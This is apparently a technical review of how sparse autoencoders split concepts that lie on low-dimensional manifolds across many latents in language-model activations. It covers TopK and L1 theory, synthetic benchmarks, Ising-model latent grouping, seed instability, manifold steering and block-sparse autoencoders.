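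In $d$ dimensions, when every coordinate is larger than $\lambda$, the residual has size $\lambda$ along each axis. Its component along the matching diagonal is $\lambda\sqrt d$, which is greater than $\lambda$ when $d \geq 2$. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any direction in the subspace other than an axis lowers the average loss if $\lambda < t/\sqrt d$. They also show that a basis padded with duplicate atoms is not a local minimum, because turning one duplicate slightly towards the diagonal lowers the loss without changing the number of latents.

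The gain shrinks quickly as the dictionary adds atoms. On a unit circle with $N$ evenly spaced atoms and nonnegative values, exact reconstruction needs values whose average sum is

$$\frac{N}{\pi}\tan\!\left(\frac{\pi}{N}\right)$$

This sum is 1.65 for three atoms, 1.27 for four, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for sixteen, and it can't fall below 1. With a small penalty weight, the loss is roughly $\lambda$ times the sum, so the first few extra atoms account for most of the reduction in loss.

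The proof shows that a larger dictionary permits a lower loss if the latents take their best possible values. An SAE's encoder may not be able to compute those values, so a trained SAE might not reach that loss.

Dalili and Mahdavi also state that the argument does not extend to TopK. TopK doesn't shrink the values it keeps, so if $k$ is at least $d$, a suitable basis can reconstruct the concept with no error left for another atom to reduce. Yet TopK SAEs split concepts in Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic experiment. They embedded a circle, a sphere and a helix in a 64-dimensional space with 5% noise, and trained SAEs with 256 latents. TopK could use four latents per input and BatchTopK used four on average, which is enough to span any of these shapes, but both assigned different atoms to different regions of a shape.

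Neither of the two mechanisms explains this result. One possible reason is that a compact dictionary and a fragmented one can have the same reconstruction error, so minimizing that error doesn't require removing the fragments that a random starting point produces.

A penalty on the number of active latents favors splitting more directly. Suppose the loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent. Reconstructing a point on the unit circle exactly with two latents gives a loss of $2\lambda$. Using one latent from a set of 32 rays gives an average loss of about $\lambda + 0.003$, which is lower if $\lambda$ is greater than about 0.003.

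### Halving the budget

Dalili and Mahdavi tested how the budget affects concepts of different dimensions. Each synthetic activation was the sum of four concepts, drawn from a set of 256 with dimensions from 1 to 16, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and budgets of 64 or 32. For each concept, they counted the atoms responsible for 90% of the squared contributions inside its subspace.

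| Subspace dimension | Atoms, $k=64$ | Atoms, $k=32$ | Variance explained, $k=64$ | Variance explained, $k=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 92.6% | 47.1% |

With the larger budget, every concept uses about twice as many atoms as it has dimensions, as we would expect from a basis with a positive and a negative atom along each axis. This may also explain why the TopK SAE of Lu and colleagues used seven to ten latents for each four-dimensional subspace.

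In such a dictionary, a 16-dimensional concept normally has 16 active latents, one from each pair. Four of these concepts would use the entire budget of 64 active latents. With a budget of 32, the SAE still represented the lower-dimensional concepts well but lost about half of the variance of the 16-dimensional ones.

Many of the atoms behind the jump to 646.8 probably contribute to several concepts, rather than being specialised pieces of one. If the dimensions are evenly distributed, 16 of the 256 concepts have 16 dimensions, and giving each of them its own 647 atoms would take more than 10,000, far more than the dictionary contains. Some of the atoms counted for a concept may mainly represent another concept that overlaps slightly with it. Bhalla and colleagues found similar sharing in their own synthetic mixtures when the active count was low.

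The experiment supports the idea that a tight budget harms high-dimensional concepts first. It doesn't test the covering bound's growth rate, because the bound compares dictionaries at a fixed error, and the error rose sharply in the experiment.

### Do wider dictionaries split concepts further?

A wider dictionary could use its additional latents to represent rare concepts or to divide common ones more finely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of allocating latents. If concept $i$ occurs in a share $p_i$ of inputs and has $n_i$ latents, the average loss is

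$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on inputs that contain concept $i$. The model assumes that every latent represents only one concept and that the concepts' subspaces are perpendicular.

A one-dimensional concept that is either present at a fixed strength or absent needs only one latent. If all concepts are like this, a dictionary with $N$ latents learns the $N$ most common ones. But if a concept is a manifold, each additional latent may reduce the loss a little more. Adding a thousandth latent for a common manifold can then reduce the loss more than adding the first latent for a rare concept.

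To calculate the effect, Michaud and colleagues assume that a concept's frequency falls with its rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that its loss falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of concepts that the SAE learns grows in proportion to its width. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary with ten times as many latents learns only about five times as many concepts. A single manifold can cause this problem. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold and $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million concepts because the manifold took up the other 97 million latents.

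Whether this happens depends on the shape of the manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on individual synthetic shapes. On a circle, the loss kept falling up to dozens of latents. On some higher-dimensional spheres, it was still falling at 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ around 0.05 for dimensions six to eight. But when they also varied the activations' lengths between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about $2d$ latents. JumpReLU SAEs showed the same pattern. Michaud and colleagues consider the effect of varying lengths the strongest argument against the problem occurring in practice, since the strength of real concepts also varies, as in the weekday data.

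This result seems to conflict with the L1 argument, because extra atoms could reduce the latent values at every length. The encoder probably explains the difference. Suppose a ReLU latent becomes active when an activation's component along the latent's direction exceeds 0.9. An activation of length 1 triggers it within 26 degrees of that direction, one of length 2 triggers it within 63 degrees, and one of length 0.5 never does, so the latent can't cover the same narrow range of angles at every length. A latent in a TopK encoder without biases can, because only the activation's direction determines which latents are active, but Michaud and colleagues did not test TopK.

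They also looked for signs of the problem in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. In two of these SAEs, latent frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 on logarithmic axes, from which they infer that $\alpha$ may be about 0.5 to 0.7. This appears to be a mistake. The slope in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, but $\alpha$ cannot be negative in their model. They caution that latent frequencies may not match concept frequencies if concepts split.

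The atoms provide a separate check, because neighbouring atoms would be almost parallel if many latents covered a low-dimensional manifold. Gemma Scope had no large group of such atoms. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined closely, those neighbours were never active in over 250 million tokens. This is evidence only against very fine splitting. The check would miss ten atoms spread evenly around a circle, for example, because each would have a cosine of just 0.81 with its neighbours. The researchers leave open whether real SAEs waste latents on manifolds.

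### Finer concepts or pieces of a larger one?

Splitting can also occur without any multi-dimensional concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe splitting as a general concept dividing into narrower ones, such as "math" into "algebra" and "geometry". In one Gemma Scope SAE, they found one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase L and another for tokens that begin with an uppercase L. To detect such splits, they train a probe on the best latent for a concept, then on the best two, and so on, and look for a jump in F1 score. Adding the second latent produced a jump for L but not for N. They do not consider this kind of split a problem in itself, because both latents are easy to identify and the distinction may be useful.

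The general concept can also end up without its own latent. *Tree SAE* gives the example of an SAE with separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation as a whole.

In a related failure, which Chanin and colleagues call *feature absorption*, the general latent remains but is inactive on some inputs that contain its concept. They trained an SAE on four one-dimensional concepts with perpendicular directions, where the second concept occurred only with the first. The SAE learned one atom for the first concept and another for the sum of the first two. When both concepts were present, only the latent for the sum was active. Similarly, in Gemma 2 2B, a latent for words that begin with S was inactive on "short", and a latent for "short" supplied the begins-with-S direction instead.

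The atom for the sum is the same diagonal as in the L1 argument. If two perpendicular concepts are both present at strength 1, separate latents need values that add up to 2, whereas one latent along the diagonal needs a value of only 1.41. An L1 penalty can therefore produce this atom whether the two axes belong to a single two-dimensional concept or to two concepts that often occur together, so the atom alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

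An SAE could learn seven weekday latents because each day is a separate concept or because it has divided a continuous circle where the data are densest. Weekdays are a poor test of these explanations because most of their activations lie near seven points. The length of a line of text would be a better test because it has many closely spaced values. If several latents each cover a range of lengths, researchers could retrain the SAE from different random starting points and compare the boundaries between the ranges. Boundaries that stayed in the same places would suggest that the latents represent finer concepts rather than arbitrary pieces of one continuous concept.

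## Do trained autoencoders keep a concept's subspace together?

Trained autoencoders mostly don't keep a concept's subspace together. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B spread concepts such as the year over many more latents than the concepts have dimensions. Together these latents preserve the concept's shape, but no small group of them contains it. After training, researchers can partly identify which latents belong to the same concept by checking which ones are active on the same inputs.

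### Capture, tiling and dilution

Suppose a concept has subspace dimension $k$ and its activations lie on a manifold $\mathcal{M}$. An SAE *captures* the concept if one fixed group $S^*$ of at most $k$ latents rebuilds every point $x$ of the manifold to within an error $\varepsilon$:

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i\in S^*} z_i(x)\,D_i\Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x\in\mathcal{M}$$

The alternative is *tiling*, in which different latents respond to different parts of the manifold. In its extreme form, *shattering*, the parts hardly overlap, and each point has its own latent or few latents. In *dilution*, neighbouring points share many active latents, but the whole concept still uses far more than $k$ latents, often about ten times as many.

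An autoencoder could represent the months of the year in any of these ways. Under capture, the same two or three latents represent January and July, with different values. Under shattering, each of the twelve months has its own latent. Under dilution, there might be 30 latents, with six active in January and five of those six still active in February. All three arrangements can have the same low reconstruction error. In *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, the interpretability company Goodfire summarizes its research and compares the group of latents under capture to a coordinate system for the curve.

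The limit of $k$ latents is slightly too strict for a standard SAE. Its latents can't be negative, so it needs at least $k+1$ of them to represent a shape that surrounds the origin, such as three for a centred circle.

### Does low error imply capture?

Bhalla and colleagues prove that it does under certain conditions. Some group of $k$ atoms must span the concept's subspace exactly. The dictionary must also be *incoherent*, which means that no two atoms have an absolute cosine similarity above a limit $\mu$, where

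$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

The limit is 0.33 for a two-dimensional concept and 0.14 for a four-dimensional one. If an idealised encoder then reconstructs the concept with error at most $\lambda$, the group of $k$ atoms captures the concept with an error proportional to $\lambda$. The constant of proportionality grows without bound as $\mu$ approaches the limit.

The theorem assumes much of its conclusion, because it requires the dictionary to already contain a basis for the concept. It then proves that the encoder will use this basis and very little else.

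The idealised encoder is orthogonal matching pursuit, a version of matching pursuit that recalculates the values of all the selected atoms after each step. Unlike a trained SAE encoder, it computes its scores over several passes, allows negative values, and can stop after $k$ atoms.

Without negative values, the conditions conflict. A centred circle needs three atoms, and at least one pair of them has an absolute cosine of 0.5 or more, above the limit of 0.33. The shared bias can't resolve this for every concept at once.

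Low error also isn't enough if the encoder can activate more than $k$ latents. Suppose two perpendicular atoms span a concept's plane, and three other atoms each have a cosine of 0.3 with both of them. The parts of these three atoms that lie outside the plane can cancel, so that the sum of the three atoms lies in the plane. All the cosines are below 0.33, yet an encoder with three active latents could rebuild that sum exactly without using either of the first two atoms. In a language model, where the budget of active latents covers every concept in the activation, many more such combinations are available.

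### Dictionaries made of points

The paper also proves an impossibility result for autoencoders such as SpaDE, whose latent values sum to 1. These autoencoders treat each atom as a landmark in activation space and reconstruct an activation as a weighted average of nearby landmarks.

Landmarks work well for a single manifold. If they lie close to a circle and leave no large gaps, a graph that connects neighbouring landmarks recovers the circle. They work less well when an activation is the sum of two concepts, such as a weekday and a temperature. A landmark near such a sum represents a combination, such as a warm Tuesday, and no landmark represents Tuesday alone.

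To state this exactly, let $\mathcal{M}_1$ and $\mathcal{M}_2$ be the two manifolds, lying in perpendicular subspaces. If the landmarks $P_j$ cover the combined manifold with precision $\varepsilon$, then every landmark satisfies

$$\mathrm{dist}(P_j, \mathcal{M}_1) \;\ge\; \min_{m_2\in\mathcal{M}_2}\lVert m_2\rVert - \varepsilon$$

The proof projects everything onto the second subspace. A landmark's component there is about as long as $m_2$, while points on $\mathcal{M}_1$ have no component there. If both concepts have vectors of length 1, every landmark is at a distance of about 1 from the weekday circle, however many landmarks there are.

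Covering combinations also takes many more landmarks. If 20 landmarks are enough for one circle, a dictionary needs 40 to represent two circles separately, but 400 to represent their combinations and 8,000 to represent the combinations of three circles.

The result depends on the landmarks being close to the combined manifold. It doesn't contradict the proof by Hindupur and colleagues that weights summing to 1 can represent any sparse combination after rescaling, because that construction places the atoms elsewhere. Bhalla and colleagues suggest another way to avoid the obstruction, in which separate blocks of weights each sum to 1, but they don't test it. The obstruction doesn't apply to standard SAEs, whose latent values don't need to have a fixed sum.

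### Forty-eight known shapes

To see which arrangement SAEs learn, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from eight types of known manifold: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six variants of each, then centred the 48 manifolds, scaled them to the same typical size and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of points from four manifolds, with very little noise added. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and $k$ between 3 and 25 on two million of these activations.

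Their measure of capture has three steps for each manifold:

1. Select the atom that explains the most variance in the manifold's true contribution to the activations, remove what it explains, and repeat until there are $n$ atoms.
2. Set all the other latents to zero, but keep the values that the SAE computed for the selected ones.
3. Compare the resulting reconstruction with the true contribution.

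If the explained variance is high when $n$ equals the subspace dimension, the SAE has captured the manifold.

Capture was best near $k=4$ and got worse in both directions. At lower $k$, the SAE reused the same atoms for unrelated manifolds. At higher $k$, many redundant latents were active at each point, and individual latents became less specific to any one manifold.

The peak at $k=4$ is hard to interpret as successful capture. The shapes have an average subspace dimension of about 2.6, so four of them need 10 to 11 directions. An SAE with four active latents has only one per manifold, too few to rebuild all four, so the peak shows only which tested value of $k$ came closest.

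The theorem offers no guarantee at a larger budget either. If we apply its incoherence condition to the whole activation, no two atoms may have an absolute cosine above about 0.05. But with 512 atoms in 128 dimensions, at least one pair must reach 0.077 or more.

The benchmark is easier than a language model in one respect. The subspaces of the 48 manifolds have 126 dimensions in total, so they could all be perpendicular in a 128-dimensional space. They overlap only because Bhalla and colleagues oriented them at random. SAEs that fail to capture manifolds here would probably do no better when the concepts need more dimensions than the space has.

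### Nine concepts in Llama

For the language-model experiments, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of the Pile. They compared five designs: an SAE with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, in which nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activation on their own. They intended to analyse only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, and 16 of the 25 did.

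They collected activations for nine concepts: colour, temperature, age, geographic location, weekday, year, formality, sentence length and political bias. Most prompts came from templates such as "They are [age] years old", and they took each activation from the last token. They then selected latents greedily for each concept, as in the synthetic benchmark, and measured how much variance the selected latents explained as more were added.

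On average across concepts and SAE designs, the explained variance levelled off only after the number of SAE features was well above the concept's subspace dimension. By this measure, the SAEs dilute the concepts. PCA described the same activations with a few components, so the data does contain the directions needed for a compact description.

The size of the excess is uncertain. In the synthetic benchmark, the target was a manifold's true contribution, but nobody knows the true contribution of "Tuesday" to a Llama activation. The activations also contain other information, such as the time of day, which varies across the weekday prompts, so some of the latents may be needed to represent it. And a concept that looks like a circle or a helix in three principal components can vary more weakly in further dimensions, like the curve in six directions. A stricter test would average out the time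 of day, then compare the SAE's explained variance with that of PCA for the same number of directions.

### Regions for weekdays and digits for years

Bhalla and colleagues plotted how strongly each SAE's ten most important latents responded to 199 different years. Neuroscientists call such plots *tuning curves* and use them to show, for instance, which edge angles a neuron in the visual cortex responds to. The latents' responses rose and fell smoothly across the years, and several latents responded to overlapping ranges of years.

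Most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to a year's last digit and others that responded to its decade. This only partly matches what tiling predicts. A latent that responds to 1914, 1924 and 1934 doesn't cover a single patch of a curve that runs through the years in order, unless the curve brings those years close together.

The pattern could also mean that a year is two concepts. Across 199 years, the last digit and the decade are almost independent, so together they would be reducible under the definition of Engels and colleagues. A dictionary with 10 latents for digits and 20 for decades could then represent every year with two active latents. Those 30 latents might be a reasonable way to represent dates, even though they look like dilution when compared with a three-dimensional helix.

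To map the space around the weekday circle, the researchers sampled points in the space of the first three principal components, passed them through each SAE and coloured each point by the latent with the highest value. The days had separate regions. The TopK SAE divided the space by angle, whereas the SAE with an L1 penalty used flat boundaries, consistent with Hindupur and colleagues' analysis of activation rules.

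Colouring points by their strongest latent divides the space into regions for any SAE, even one that captures the circle with three latents. The evidence for tiling is that the regions correspond to individual days.

### Finding groups from on-off patterns

If an SAE doesn't keep a concept's latents together, researchers can try to group them after training. Engels and colleagues did this using the similarity between atoms. That measure is no more reliable under tiling than under capture, because atoms that tile distant parts of a manifold can point in very different directions.

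Bhalla and colleagues instead look for latents whose activity depends on one another. They record only whether each latent is on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$) and fit an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ accounts for what remains between latents $i$ and $j$ once the model knows the states of all the others. With only two latents, the coupling has a simple form:

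$$J = \frac{1}{4}\log\frac{p_{\text{both on}}\; p_{\text{both off}}}{p_{\text{only first on}}\; p_{\text{only second on}}}$$

The table applies it to three invented pairs.

| Pair of latents | Each is on | Both are on | Second is on, given the first | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and independent | 90% | 81% | 90% | 0 |
| Rare and usually together | 1% | 0.9% | 90% | 2.3 |
| Rarely together | 10% | 0.1% | 1% | −0.6 |

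The common pair is on together 90 times as often as the rare pair, but only because each of its latents is on most of the time. The coupling distinguishes the two pairs, while the conditional frequency is 90% for both.

The model can also remove indirect connections. Suppose latents A and B each have a coupling of 1 with latent C but none with each other, and all fields are zero. The states of A and B then have a correlation of 0.58 even though $J_{AB}$ is 0. This works only if the dictionary contains C. If two concepts occur together because of a topic that has no latent, their latents may still have a direct coupling.

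The sign of a coupling shows how two latents share a concept. Couplings are positive under capture, because the concept's latents are active together, and negative under shattering, because one latent replaces another as the concept's value changes. Dilution produces a mixture of the two. Strong couplings of either sign can therefore indicate that latents belong together, and Bhalla and colleagues ignore the sign when they form groups.

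To describe a group $G$, they then average the signs over all its pairs:

$$\rho(G) = \frac{\text{positive pairs} - \text{negative pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A small group with $\rho$ near 1 fits capture, a large one with $\rho$ near −1 fits shattering, and a large one with $\rho$ near 0 fits dilution. Judging whether a group is small or large requires knowing the concept's subspace dimension, so this test can't determine the dimension by itself.

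Fitting the model exactly would require summing over every on-off pattern, and 512 latents have $2^{512}$ of them. Researchers instead fit it by predicting each latent's state from the states of the others. An algorithm that detects communities in networks then divides the latents into groups. To check the groups, Bhalla and colleagues apply PCA to the latent values in each one and look for a sharp drop in explained variance after the first few components.

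In the synthetic benchmark, the groups matched the true manifolds best when $k$ was between about 8 and 16. This range contains the 10 or 11 directions the activations need, so a budget large enough for all four manifolds seems to help grouping more than the budget at which capture peaked.

Two latents with a coupling of zero are independent once we know the others, by a theorem in statistics that assumes every on-off pattern can occur. TopK violates this assumption because it fixes the number of active latents, which also makes all latents compete. The couplings in the synthetic benchmark are therefore only approximate. The problem is smaller in the main Llama search, which used BatchTopK.

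### Which concepts did the groups recover?

Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with four other measures: similarity between atoms, conditional co-activation (how often one latent is on given that another is), correlation between latent values, and pointwise mutual information. For each of colours, weekdays and temperature, they used labelled prompts to choose the three best latents, then checked whether each measure grouped the nine latents by concept. The Ising couplings and conditional co-activation did so most clearly, while similarity between atoms and correlation between latent values failed.

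The comparison used only nine preselected latents, and a much simpler statistic did about as well on them as the Ising model. The Ising model should do better than that statistic on a full dictionary, which contains very common latents like the first pair in the table, but the comparison didn't include one.

The researchers then ran the whole procedure on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents and recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups. They also found a group they hadn't looked for, related to uncertainty in scientific text, which seems to track how imprecise a measurement is. There is no labelled data for this concept, so its interpretation is less certain than those of the other three.

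Another result suggests that the dictionary is less fragmented than its latent values. For weekdays and colours, the researchers found that projecting the activations onto the space spanned by the three best atoms showed the concept's shape more faithfully than reconstructing them from the three latents' values. A few atoms can therefore point in useful directions even though the encoder doesn't use them consistently across the concept.

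Bhalla and colleagues call the grouping "a workaround, not a solution". Latents that respond to parts of several concepts make the couplings less distinct. The method is least reliable under dilution, the arrangement that trained SAEs seem to have, because dilution doesn't produce clear groups as capture and shattering do.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points often learn different latents. Bhalla and colleagues argue that we should expect this if concepts are manifolds, because many bases and tilings describe the same shape equally well. When they compared SAEs of different designs, the atoms matched poorly, but the latent values placed one concept's activations in very similar arrangements. Accurate reconstruction explains some of this agreement, since two SAEs that rebuild the same activations must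 both preserve their arrangement.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested the idea more directly. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting point, and counted an atom as reappearing in another SAE if any atom there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. About 52% of the atoms reappeared in almost every SAE, and about 10% in almost none. The unstable atoms of one SAE occupied nearly the same subspace as those of another, although the individual atoms differed.

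They reproduced this in a synthetic dictionary where 80 directions were spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 directions almost every time, but an atom from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other SAEs. The plane itself was recoverable, so the subspace was stable even though its basis varied between SAEs.

Manifolds such as weekdays probably don't account for most of the instability in GPT-2. The unstable atoms have an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, so they span much of the space rather than a few planes. The unstable latents also respond mainly to rare surface patterns. Automatic descriptions mention substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones. Removing unstable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and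 colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents. They caution that their results don't show that every unstable latent comes from a shared subspace.

The SAE design also affects stability. At similar active counts, 9.8% of latents were unstable with TopK, 3.4% with JumpReLU and only 0.3% with an L1 penalty, although the L1 version explained less variance. With TopK, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8%, which fits the idea that a larger budget leads to redundant latents. But all these SAEs learned from the same activations, so the geometry of the concepts can't be the only cause of instability. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of it to the encoder and decoder learning separate directions for each latent.

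Other evidence suggests that many latents are stable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of different widths on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Between 26% and 59% had matches in SAEs trained on different kinds of text. They interpret this as support for concepts with single directions.

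Both views could be right about different concepts. If manifolds cause instability, the latents for years and colours should reappear less often than the latents for equally common concepts that have one direction. Researchers could check this with existing SAEs, but none of these studies does.

### Active sets that change with an adjective

The set of latents that a single SAE activates for a concept can also be unstable. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared a noun's active latents in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". If latents stood for independent properties, adding "yellow" would add latents and leave those for "shovel" active. In 200 sets of prompts with up to five adjectives, 20% to 60% of the noun's latents typically switched off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives.

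Tiling would explain this if an adjective moves the noun's activation to another part of a manifold, where other latents take over. This fits the finding that about 80% of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers had scores close to zero at the noun, as if the activation had just left their region. Bolik and colleagues also argue that interference between atoms can't explain the whole loss. Feature absorption also seems insufficient, because Matryoshka SAEs, which aim to reduce it, showed a similar pattern.

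However, they didn't measure any manifolds, and the noun's activation may change for other reasons. Some of the information a language model represents for "shovel" alone may be unnecessary in "yellow shovel". Applying the test to a concept with a known shape would be more informative. For example, researchers could change only the temperature in a sentence and check whether the lost latents are those for neighbouring temperatures.

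### Steering with one latent

Researchers often try to control a model by adding a latent's atom to the model's activations. This moves an activation in a straight line, so if the concept lies on a curved manifold, the activation usually leaves the curve. For example, if weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1 and the current day is at 0 degrees, a unit-length atom pointing towards 90 degrees can be added at different strengths. At strength 1, the activation moves to 45 degrees and is 1.41 from the centre. At strength 3, it moves to 72 degrees and is 3.16 from the centre. Landing exactly on the day at 90 degrees also requires removing the current day's component.

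*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares straight and curved paths in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers averaged the activations for each answer to questions such as "What is four months after January?" and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. The model's probabilities shifted through the concept's values in order when the activation followed the curve. With a straight line, they jumped between values that weren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any of the concept's values.

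On a weekday circle, the midpoint of the straight line between two neighbouring days is at 90% of the radius. For days that are three apart, it is at only 22%, close to the centre, where the angle barely distinguishes one day from another. Long steps should therefore cause more trouble than short ones.

Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how well distances between activations predict distances between the model's output distributions, calculating the output distances along a second fitted curve. The table gives the correlations.

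| Concept | Distance along the curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Straight lines do badly, but least so for weekdays. This agrees with the earlier experiment in Mistral, where the answer depended mainly on a point's angle and much less on its distance from the centre. Leaving the manifold is therefore harmful only if later layers respond to the direction in which the activation leaves.

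*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar difference for distributions of numbers with means between 300 and 700. Steering in a straight line pushed a model's predictions far from any of the intended distributions, while steering along the manifold kept them closer.

These experiments used straight lines between average activations, so they don't measure how well single SAE latents work. How to change a concept's value using latents depends on how the SAE represents the concept. Under shattering, switching one latent off and another on would put the activation back on the manifold. Under capture, researchers would have to set a few latents jointly. Dilution is the hardest case, because researchers would first have to find the many overlapping latents involved, then adjust them in the right proportions.

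## Does giving each unit several directions help, and how many does it need?

Giving each unit several directions helps keep a concept from being split across units, at least in synthetic data and some vision models. For the vision model DINOv3, the most compact descriptions usually have two to four directions per unit. This is the best setting shared by all units in a dictionary, so we can't infer from it how many directions any one concept needs.

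### Selecting whole blocks

A *block* is a group of latents that an autoencoder switches on or off together. If each block has $b$ latents, block $g$ has a vector of coordinates $z_g$ and a matrix $D_g$ whose $b$ columns are its atoms. The reconstruction is a sum over the set $S$ of active blocks:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g\in S} D_g z_g$$

The autoencoder selects blocks by the norm $\lVert z_g\rVert$, the length of the block's coordinate vector. It uses *block sparsity*, which means that few blocks are active but an active block can use all its latents. The norm measures how strongly the concept is present, and the direction of $z_g$ shows which value it has.

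Suppose block A has coordinates (2.2, 2) and block B has (2.5, 0). Their norms are 2.97 and 2.5, so an autoencoder that keeps only the block with the larger norm keeps both of A's coordinates. TopK with two latents would instead keep 2.5 and 2.2, losing A's second coordinate.

Fel and colleagues trace the idea to two older methods. The group lasso, which Yuan and Lin introduced in 2006, is a form of regression that keeps or drops whole groups of variables. Independent subspace analysis, which Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied to natural images in 2000, learns subspaces of a preset size. It uses the length of an image's projection onto a subspace and ignores where in the subspace the projection falls, much as some cells in the visual cortex respond to an edge regardless of its exact location. Block-sparse autoencoders keep the position within the subspace, because it identifies the concept's value.

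Despite its similar name, the "group-sparse autoencoder" in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) gives each unit only one direction. It groups a latent's values for an image and its matching text, so that both inputs activate the same latents.

### Why count blocks and not latents?

Fel and colleagues derive block sparsity from the additive mixture of manifolds, in which an activation is a sum of points from a few concepts' manifolds. They also assume that every concept lies in a subspace of the same dimension $b$. Each concept is present with probability $\pi$, independently of the others, and when present, its coordinates are uniformly distributed over a ball of radius $R$ and volume $V$. The activation also contains Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction.

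An absent concept contributes $\log(1-\pi)$ to the log-probability of the coordinates, and a present one contributes $\log\pi - \log V$. Finding the most probable coordinates is then the same as minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x-\sum_g D_g z_g\Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lvert S\rvert, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2\log\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,V\right)$$

The penalty depends only on $\lvert S\rvert$, the number of active blocks. The coordinates inside a block don't add to it, because every position in the ball was equally likely.

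The argument also explains why selection should use the norm. If we rotate a block's atoms within their subspace and rotate the coordinates to match, the reconstruction stays the same. A selection rule shouldn't depend on this arbitrary choice of rotation, and the norm is the property of the coordinates that no rotation changes.

Fel and colleagues note that $V$ grows with $b$, so a larger block must remove more error to justify activating it. But how much more depends on the unit of length. With $R = 10$, going from one dimension to three raises $\lambda$ by $5.3\sigma^2$. Measuring the same data in a unit ten times as large makes $R = 1$, and the increase is only $0.7\sigma^2$. The derivation therefore supports the form of the penalty but does not establish how large the penalty for each extra dimension should be.

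### Three encoders

Finding the exact best set of blocks is computationally infeasible in general, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations, called block-sparse featurizers. All three rebuild the activation with the sum above, but each computes and selects the coordinates differently.

| Variant | Coordinates | Active blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | From a separately learned encoder | The $k$ blocks with the largest norms |
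| Grassmannian | From the block's own atoms | The $k$ blocks with the largest norms |
| Group lasso | From a separately learned encoder | Every block whose norm exceeds its threshold |

In the Grassmannian variant, the atoms of a block are perpendicular to each other and have length one. The encoder computes $z_g = \gamma D_g^{\top}x$, where all blocks share the learned scale $\gamma$. Training gradually pulls the atoms away from right angles, so the researchers make them perpendicular again every 20 steps.

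The group lasso variant learns a threshold $\theta_g$ for each block and shortens the coordinate vector by that amount:

$$z_g \leftarrow \max\!\left(1-\frac{\theta_g}{\lVert z_g\rVert},\,0\right) z_g$$

With a threshold of 1, block A from the example becomes (1.46, 1.33) and block B becomes (1.5, 0). Every active block shrinks, but the ratio between its coordinates doesn't change.

This variant also penalises the sum of the blocks' norms, which removes one cause of splitting. Unlike the L1 penalty described above, this penalty doesn't favour extra atoms between the axes of a concept's subspace, because rotating a block's axes doesn't change its norm.

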